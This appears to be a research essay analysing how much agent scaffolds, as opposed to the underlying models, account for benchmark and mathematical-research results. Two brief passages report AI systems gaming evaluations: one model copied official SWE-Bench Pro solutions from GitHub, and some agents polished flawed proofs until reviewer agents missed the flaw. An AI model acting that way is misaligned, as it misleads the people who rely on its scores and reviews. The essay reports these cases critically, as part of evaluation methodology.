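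The matrix result required no new facts about the world, because it follows from the definition of matrix multiplication. The scoring function tested the proposals so that the model didn't have to, and showed which ones were worth developing. In the engineering tasks, the scores did add new information, because the scaffold tested scheduling rules on past workloads from Google's data centres and timed programs on real chips. One resulting rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, according to Novikov and colleagues.

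They also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the "no evolution" version, every call started from the same initial program, much like best-of-n with a reliable scorer. The full system did better with the same amount of computation on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when a single small model made all the proposals, so the scaffold didn't make up for a weaker model. None of these tests replaced the model's edits with random ones, so they don't show how well an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would have done.

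The improved matrix program took 15 successive edits. As in the 20-step task, saving each improvement takes far fewer calls than waiting for one answer that contains them all.

### Simpler searches

Some problems don't need such a long series of edits. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other includes in each prompt a few earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of \$20 per problem.

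Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve, and sampling with earlier programs in the prompt did so on six. The table shows the best results on four of the nine problems, where higher scores are better. AlphaEvolve used older models and probably a much larger budget.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Earlier programs in the prompt |
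|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points that avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences mean little. The kissing number is a clear exception, since none of the simpler searches came near 593. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports more benefit from a full evolutionary method. With one fixed model, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method on 26 circles, and on 32 circles only the full method beat AlphaEvolve.

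In independent sampling, the model writes a program that searches for a good arrangement, and a processor runs it, perhaps for many minutes. The processor computes the final coordinates, which the model might never have produced as text. So even the success of independent sampling doesn't support the view that scaffolds only select from what the model already outputs. The $np$ bound still limits the chance of getting a particular program, but not what that program finds.

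How people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve improved one bound, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three of their methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem suggests putting larger circles in the centre and names a suitable optimisation package. With this prompt, it reached its best known result in all three runs, compared with one of three when the prompt contained little expert knowledge.

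Noisy scores can also mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues had three automatic methods design scaffolds for contest mathematics. Each method tested dozens of scaffolds on a small set of questions and chose the best. On new questions, all the chosen scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote. Luck could easily explain this. If 50 scaffolds were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 9 points better than it was. Retesting the most promising fifth of the scaffolds on more questions largely solved the problem.

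### Is outside help a "one-time trick"?

dxu classed retrieval, like chain of thought, as a trick that works only once. For a fixed library, that is right. Once the prompt contains every relevant paper, fetching the same papers again adds no information. Before that point, retrieval can take many rounds, because one page may reveal what to search for next.

Tests and experiments are different because they keep producing new results. AlphaEvolve's fifteenth edit built on scores that didn't exist when the run began, so no library could have supplied them. This can continue as long as the model proposes things worth testing and something can score them. Novikov and colleagues see the need for automatic scoring as a limitation of their system, because it excludes tasks that require experiments by hand.

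### Whose capability is it?

dxu also pointed out that a model given a finished solution in its prompt shows hardly any ability by repeating it. That is plainly right, and the same objection applies to a lesser extent whenever the people who build a scaffold put knowledge into it. Two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve made progress on and advised on how to state them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues note that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied the system to 67 problems, found that a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could decide whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

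But nobody knew the 48-multiplication method beforehand, so it could not have been in the prompt. When a scaffold produces a new result, its builders can have supplied at most part of the solution.

When a benchmark has known answers, the scaffold can supply much more of the solution. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people believe or want. One example is predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each builder model saw 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold several times. Qian and colleagues then tested the scaffolds on 3,900 questions.

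GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold and averaged 76.3% across 57 scaffolds. It scored 91.2% with the best of these, which GPT-5.5 designed, and 93.9% with a scaffold designed by people. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

Much of this gain seems to come from ordinary code. In 18 runs with records of which answers came from fixed code or rules instead of the model, scaffolds with a larger share of such answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). Stronger builders wrote both more code and better code, so the correlation doesn't show how much the code itself added. But in one run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically all the questions and scored 87.9%. Recording this as a score for GPT-5.4-mini would be misleading, since the scaffold hardly used that model.

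The code also relied partly on regularities in the benchmarks. In one of the four, the wording usually reveals whether a character saw something change, and scaffolds that exploited this scored up to 100%. Rules based on such wording might be useless for understanding a real conversation.

Qian and colleagues found larger gains where the model's own score was lower, and suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities the model has but doesn't use reliably. But this pattern would appear even if the model contributed nothing. A program that ignored the model and always scored 85% would beat a model at 40% by 45 points and one at 80% by 5 points. The runs in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold are better evidence. Its score rose by 17 to 22 points without help from a stronger model, though it did have the 195 answers and could test its code.

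Even with complete data, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Five builders also wrote scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. The table compares their average results for the two models.

| Model | Without a scaffold | With a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 76.1% | 87.1% |

The stronger model with a scaffold scored 38.3 points more than the weaker model without one. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 27.3 of these points and the scaffold for 11.0. If we add the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for 26.2 points and the model for 12.1.

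The best way to give credit depends on the question. To predict how a model will do on a new kind of problem, for which nobody has written special code, it makes sense to credit the model only with what it does using general tools such as a search engine or an interpreter. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers should look at the whole system, including any specialised code that users could plausibly write or obtain. They should also replace the model with a much weaker one. If the system does just as well, as the scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 presumably would, restricting access to the tested model would do little to reduce the danger.

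## How much scaffolds change the scores of a fixed model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. To measure the scaffold's effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold, which is harder than it sounds.

### What a fair comparison needs

The model must be the same with and without the scaffold, including its weights and reasoning settings. Lin and Xu's test of Python, for instance, probably compared two models with different training. The baseline also needs as much computation as the scaffold. If a scaffold uses ten times as many tokens as a single answer, a fair baseline is a vote among ten answers, or one answer with a token limit ten times as high.

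Researchers should also state the baseline, because on a task that requires a web search, almost any agent looks impressive next to a model without tools. The people who build a scaffold shouldn't tune it on the test questions, because the scaffold may then exploit regularities found only in that test, as some scaffolds did in Qian and colleagues' experiment.

Small samples also make the effect of a scaffold harder to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 percentage points, or four tasks. But when the experimenters reran one combination of model and scaffold with identical settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%.

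Taking the difference between the best and worst scaffold exaggerates the effect of chance. Suppose four scaffolds each have a 60% chance of solving any given task. On 15 tasks, the best and worst of the four will differ by about 26 percentage points on average. The difference would be smaller if some tasks were almost always solved and others almost never.

### Converting a gain into training compute

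Five points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Let $P(C)$ be the score of a bare model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and $P^*(C)$ the score of the same model with a scaffold. The method finds the amount $C'$ that a bare model would need to reach the higher score:

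$$P(C') = P^*(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without the scaffold would take five times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, because the difference in training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. One enhancement was LATS, a scaffold that searches a tree of possible actions, tests the code the model writes and has the model review its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Outside estimates suggested that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute, which implies that LATS helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold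 increase in training compute would have.

But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation to answer each question, so this comparison doesn't meet the matched-compute requirement. It shows that computation used in answering can replace some of the computation used in training, but not how much the tree search added beyond 80 ordinary attempts.

Selection alone can produce a large compute-equivalent gain. With AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, a 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of over 100 from the extra samples. dxu could accept that figure and still maintain that scaffolds only select.

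The unit can also make a small improvement look large. If ten times as much training compute adds only one point on some benchmark, a scaffold that adds five points has a gain of $10^5$, even though five points may not matter much. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but they extrapolated from just two models and call the estimate very uncertain.

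For many scaffolds they gave no figure, because the bare model couldn't do the task. Examples are Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and an agent that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to laboratory robots. A model that only produces text can't do either task, however much computation goes into its training, so $C'$ in the formula has no value.

When a model can play Minecraft only with a scaffold, the difference mostly reflects access to the game rather than a new capability. Without the scaffold, the model can't act in the game, just as a person can't without a keyboard. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different agent scaffolds on the same tasks instead, so that every version of the system can at least attempt them.

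### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

To forecast how well agents would do on several benchmarks, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built one deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of real software bugs and feature requests. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

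Both scaffolds could run code and edit files, so access to tools in general doesn't explain the 29-point gap. But it's unclear how much of it comes from better design. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds often use more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. The 62.2% is also the best result on a public leaderboard, where many teams could see how well their scaffolds did on this test.

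According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark can no longer measure frontier capability, because the best systems saturated it and models may have seen its older problems during training. The paper also cites studies of similar benchmarks in which weak tests let some faulty solutions pass and some problem descriptions already contained the solution.

Such flaws affect comparisons between scaffolds as well as between models, since one scaffold may make them easier to exploit than another. On the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model with network access copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the experimenters blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with web access could therefore score higher only because it lets the model find the answers.

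### Splitting the variation between models and scaffolds

With several models and several scaffolds, researchers can estimate both effects at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores into four parts, which we can write as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ is above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for scaffold $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ measures how well that scaffold suits that model, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the variation between repeated runs $r$.

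We can apply this to Qian and colleagues' averages for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, with and without a scaffold. Ignoring variation between runs, the model accounts for 49% of the variance, the scaffold for 44% and the interaction for 7%. If Gemini-3.5-flash had scored 5 points more than GPT-5.4-mini in both conditions, the scaffold's share would have been 96%, although its effect on GPT-5.4-mini would have been the same. A share of variance therefore depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers include.

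*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks such as programming, browsing and reproducing scientific results. HAL typically runs each model in two scaffolds, one made for the benchmark and a general one in which the model does everything by writing Python code.

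They first used a regression to predict accuracy from the price of a run and the benchmark. They used the logit of accuracy, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Price and benchmark explained about half of the variance (adjusted $R^2$ = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold to this regression improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

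This doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The regression controls for price, and stronger models usually cost more, so the price term probably captures some of the difference between models. All 18 were also frontier models when they came out, and including much weaker ones would increase the share attributed to models.

The design may also favour scaffolds, because each model gets a single term that has to fit every benchmark, while most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and their terms have to fit only that one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that when a scaffold is tested on a single benchmark, its general quality can't be separated from how well it suits that benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted and that many of their results depend on using HAL's general scaffold as the baseline.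 They describe the post as a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance.

Individual comparisons still show large differences. In some cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the price. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold for software tasks and 34% with the general one. GPT-5 scored 46% with the software scaffold and 12% with the general one.

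The same scaffold doesn't help every model. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files, switching from HAL's general scaffold to one designed for web research made some models better and others worse. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. A leaderboard that uses one scaffold therefore partly ranks models by how well they suit that scaffold.

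In other tests, scaffolds have affected accuracy much less. Dan and colleagues tested open-weight models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and found that the choice of scaffold affected cost more than it affected accuracy.

### Do better models gain less?

If scaffolds mainly make up for models' weaknesses, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Model* with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. They compared mini-SWE-agent, which does little more than let a model type commands, with OpenCode, a full product with many tools.

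On a sample of 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a change of only ten tasks, so chance could explain some of it. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped those in the middle more and hardly helped the weakest or the strongest. This may be because weak models can't use a complicated scaffold and strong ones don't need it for this kind of task.

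Hu and colleagues also found shrinking gains on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to the OpenHands scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, from 52.8%, but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5 points, from 64.9%. Gains in points can shrink because a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement, but OpenHands also increased the odds of success by less, multiplying them by about 1.8 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

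The pattern was reversed on more open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. OpenCode gave weaker models no consistent benefit, but on the full set of 200 tasks it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%.

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones helped. With Qwen3.7-Max, better file tools raised the score by 4.6 points, and helpers for examining the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the submission raised it by 5.9. These helpers suit ProgramBench particularly well, so they may be less useful elsewhere. General helpers for planning, coding and testing lowered the score. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later.

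In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before collecting data that frontier models would depend less on the scaffold. He compared three designs. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model serves as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points, excluding runs that failed because of a particular software error.

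| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

At the easier level, the prediction held for the three Claude models. At the harder level, the strongest of them gained the most, rising from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. ReAct used more tool calls and output tokens on average than the other scaffolds, so their higher scores didn't come from using more of either.

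However, the 28-point gap shrinks to 14 points if failed runs count as wrong answers. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had to use a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Both raised Opus's score over ReAct's by about the same amount, so the tools could account for much of the difference. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct measure both the scaffold's design and its tools.

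*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that a different Zhao and colleagues compared six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single small coding model's scores differed by up to 44 points. Because this result covers only one model, it doesn't show how the differences change as models get stronger.

So the gains seem to shrink on familiar tasks that stronger models can do with a simple loop, and they can grow on harder tasks where only strong models can use a complicated scaffold. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests a reason. Parts of a scaffold that compensate for a weakness, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but the need for parts that manage context doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. Any task longer than the context window will need some scaffold.

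Hu and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, and so did Starace. A scaffold that makes such a model plan may only replace planning that the model would have done itself with extended reasoning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about dxu's narrower claim about what a scaffold adds to a model that already reasons at length.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the reasoning model's best scores were 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on which levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs.

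The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model decides what to write in its visible notes, and the harness carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is also large when the setting is the same:

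| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% (\$26,098) | 98.6% (\$17,332) |
| High | 54.8% (\$40,705) | 99.9% (\$18,817) |
| Low | 17.5% (\$38,166) | 98.0% (\$21,298) |

The better scaffold, the adapter, also used 49% fewer tokens in total on games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting. Extra computation therefore can't explain its higher scores. A likely explanation is that, with the Standard harness, Astra loses reasoning that it didn't put in its notes and has to redo some of it.

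The adapter gives Astra back its earlier work, and the Standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game. One could therefore describe the 37 points as what Astra loses when its memory is taken away, rather than as a capability that the adapter adds. This fits dxu's view that a scaffold draws out what the model can already do. But the comparison with best-of-n doesn't fit, because the adapter changes what the model sees before each move instead of choosing among answers.

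The example also shows how easily people can credit a model with a scaffold's effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore led by 55 points on the same harness, and the other 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

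### When a higher score is evidence of a new capability

A scaffold can raise the average score by making new tasks possible or only by making the model more reliable, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a model scores 33% in single attempts and 62% with a scaffold. If it had a 33% chance on every task, three independent attempts and a perfect checker would give 70%, so the scaffold would have done nothing that best-of-n couldn't do. If it instead always solved the same 33% of tasks and always failed the rest, more independent attempts wouldn't help, and the scaffold would have made another 29% of tasks possible.

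To tell these cases apart, researchers need results for each task. They need to find tasks that the bare model fails over many attempts, with the same tools and total computation as the scaffolded model, and then check that the scaffolded model solves them repeatedly. The tasks also need to be new to the scaffold's builders. Otherwise some of the success could come from what the builders knew about the test, or from luck if they tried many scaffolds and kept the best.

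None of the comparisons above reports such a test, so they can't show that a scaffold gave a model a capability, in the sense of letting it solve problems that repeated sampling could not. They do show that a low score with one scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort with the Standard harness, although the same model could score 98%.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety margin in case someone later builds a better scaffold, so that precautions begin before a model reaches a concerning level of capability.

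## Whether scaffolds can supply the ability to do original research

The LessWrong dispute was about research, which most benchmarks don't test. Fixing a reported bug takes skill, but someone else has already chosen the problem and can say when it is solved. Researchers often have to do both themselves.

### Two views of research

dxu calls the hard parts of research "generation" and "synthesis". Besides finding hypotheses worth testing, generation includes designing an experiment that gives real insight. Synthesis means interpreting the results, and in dxu's view the right conclusion is very rarely just that the hypothesis was right or wrong. Both are hard even for very bright people, so dxu thinks such insights must already lie within a model's reach before a scaffold can bring them out.

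Cirstea thinks that almost all research builds on the literature, and that even more innovative research often combines existing concepts, though at a higher level of abstraction or from more distant fields. Cirstea admits that this view may reflect a personal habit of drawing heavily on the literature. If the view is right, a model that can search thousands of papers has an advantage even in coming up with ideas. Cirstea accepts that models probably have worse research taste than the best researchers, and that this would be noticeable if they could test only a few ideas. Making many quick attempts would help most where something measurable correlates with quality.

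A lot depends on how reliable that signal is. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is worth a paper and each idea costs \$10 to test. With a perfect automatic check, finding a good idea costs about \$10,000. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ideas would pass about 100 of them for every good one, and an expert checking one a day would need over three months to get through them all. Many cheap attempts can therefore make up for poor taste in choosing ideas, but only if something else judges the results reliably.

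### What each view predicts

If researchers improve the scaffold but keep the model fixed, dxu expects slow gains like those of best-of-n, so a model that starts far below human level would stay there. Cirstea expects larger gains, mainly on problems with good feedback. In the thread under Gillen's post, one participant expected the AI Scientist's papers to improve significantly with better prompts, more rounds of reflection and more computing time for experiments.

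Keeping the scaffold fixed and improving the model is a weaker test. dxu expects a large gain because a better model has a different base distribution, but Cirstea also expected fast progress from better models. A gain would count against Cirstea's view only if no practical amount of scaffolding let the older model catch up.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

The first version of the AI Scientist, from August 2024, needed people to supply a starting program. It ran experiments, wrote papers, and had an automated reviewer, which one participant in the thread considered close to human level for machine learning papers.

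Outside experts had judged the papers harshly. In the thread, one participant who had spent about a month trying to get intellectual work out of AI systems thought work of this quality was useless, while another thought it sometimes reached the level of a workshop paper.

The second version, from 2025, no longer needs a starting program and searches a tree of possible experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's developers entered three papers for double-blind review at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

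One success in three is weak evidence of quality. If a mediocre paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, three such papers would have a 66% chance of at least one acceptance. Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of a language research conference, but people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

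The AI Scientist's progress is also weak evidence about scaffolds, because better models came out between the two versions. A fair test would run both versions with the same model and give reviewers the papers mixed together, without telling them which version produced each one.

### Better scaffolds for mathematical research

Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) is a scaffold for standard Gemini models with no special training. A coordinator agent agrees on a question and goals with the user, then assigns the goals to parallel workstreams. These can search the literature, write and run code, and call Gemini Deep Think, a system that spends extra computation on reasoning. A workstream can't finish until all the agents reviewing its report approve it. The scaffold also records failed approaches for use in later attempts.

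Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the AI co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), including three that no system had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly uses, solved 19%.

This is weaker evidence against dxu's view than it looks, because the two systems worked under different conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. The AI co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem, no token limit and access to Deep Think. On a separate internal set of 100 research problems, the co-mathematician did significantly better than a single call to Deep Think. So access to Deep Think doesn't fully explain its advantage on that set, but the extra computation might.

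A score for many independent attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing. A model can solve more problems on this benchmark with repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in its web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold, but eight different problems across the two runs.

Some of the solutions suggest that the scaffold did more than select. In a problem about geometric tilings, it turned the central question into a long list of true-or-false conditions and solved them with standard software. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was much harder. They could also run code, but their setup made it difficult to develop and test a larger program. In another problem, the scaffold found the exact statements of the theorems it needed in the literature, which is the kind of help Cirstea expected from retrieval.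 The other models used more general theorems and couldn't match their conditions to the problem.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. One workstream produced examples that didn't settle the question, and a sharper conjecture. During the review, another agent identified a method that could prove the original statement. The resulting proof had a gap, and a reviewer agent rejected it. Lackenby found a clever strategy in the rejected proof and saw how to fill the gap.

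The strategy emerged from an exchange between the system's agents, not from a single model call. But Lackenby had chosen the problem, and he recognised the value of a proof the system had marked as wrong. He thought the system worked best when its user knew the area. Zheng and colleagues say that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do next when a plan runs into unexpected difficulty. They also found that agents occasionally revised a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer see the flaw.

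#### Aletheia

Aletheia, also from Google DeepMind, does more of the work without people. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes its loop of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which resembles Huang and Yang's method for olympiad problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that it uses an advanced version of Deep Think and relies heavily on tools. It wrote a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. In a trial on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved four autonomously.

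Aletheia was also tested on FirstProof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their current research. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most expert assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, though they disagreed about one of them. An internal OpenAI model solved about five, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

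To find out what the loop adds, one would need to know how many of these problems Deep Think could solve alone with the same computation. As a partial comparison, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists expert-graded scores of 91.9% for Aletheia and 76.7% for Gemini 3 Deep Think on 30 difficult olympiad-style proof problems. But the two scores may not come from the same version of Deep Think or the same amount of computation, and olympiad problems have known solutions.

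#### Fixed models with and without extra scaffolding

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a more controlled test using conjectures about integer sequences. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, so a program could check the result. The basic scaffold was a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and mathematical software. One variant added 476,000 mathematics papers, and another added subagents, a memory and a to-do list.

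On 100 conjectures, with a limit of \$200 each, neither addition affected accuracy. This supports dxu's narrower claim, because the models already had tools and could work in many steps, and further scaffolding didn't help. But with 100 conjectures, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small gain. It is also a weak test of retrieval, because there may have been little to find. The papers went only up to 2022, and for nearly half of the conjectures in the full set, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence listed no references.

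On the full set of 492 conjectures, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 with the simple loop and a limit of \$50 per conjecture. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 at a similar cost per solution. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro in a much more elaborate search that kept a population of partial proofs and ranked them. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. But the two systems used different models as well as different scaffolds, and Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple loop would show whether the elaborate search had helped.

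Each tenfold increase in spending on computation led to solutions for roughly another 10% of the conjectures. This growth is logarithmic, as dxu might expect, but the share of problems solved can also grow this way just because a test mixes easy and hard problems.

### Different models in the same scaffold

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested different models with the same scaffold. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had criticised using the whole collection as a benchmark because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. For this test, he chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult.

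Five models each attempted every conjecture once, using the same scaffold and the same nominal limits of \$300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra accidentally had a larger budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, but Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most \$300 at the true prices.

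Two solutions out of 68 could be luck, so more attempts are useful. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts only with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different scaffold. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
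| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 548: trees in graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571: graphs that avoid a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the original run, every time it tried. The other four models failed all eight of their attempts at these problems, which would happen only once in 256 times if each attempt had an even chance of success. The difference between the models is therefore probably real, at least with this budget.

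A better model succeeded where older ones failed in the same scaffold, as dxu would expect. But one attempt per problem doesn't show whether the older models could have succeeded with more attempts or a better scaffold. More attempts might not have helped, since Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost over \$220,000.

Problem 1 shows how hard it can be to tell a new idea from a recombination. In the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, every group of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} have the same property, but their largest number is 8 instead of 7. Erdős asked how small the largest number $N$ can be in such a set of $n$ numbers. He conjectured that there is some constant $c > 0$ with

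$$N \ge c\,2^n$$

for every such set. Astra disproved this by using linear algebra to construct sets for which $N/2^n$ is as small as one likes. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one.

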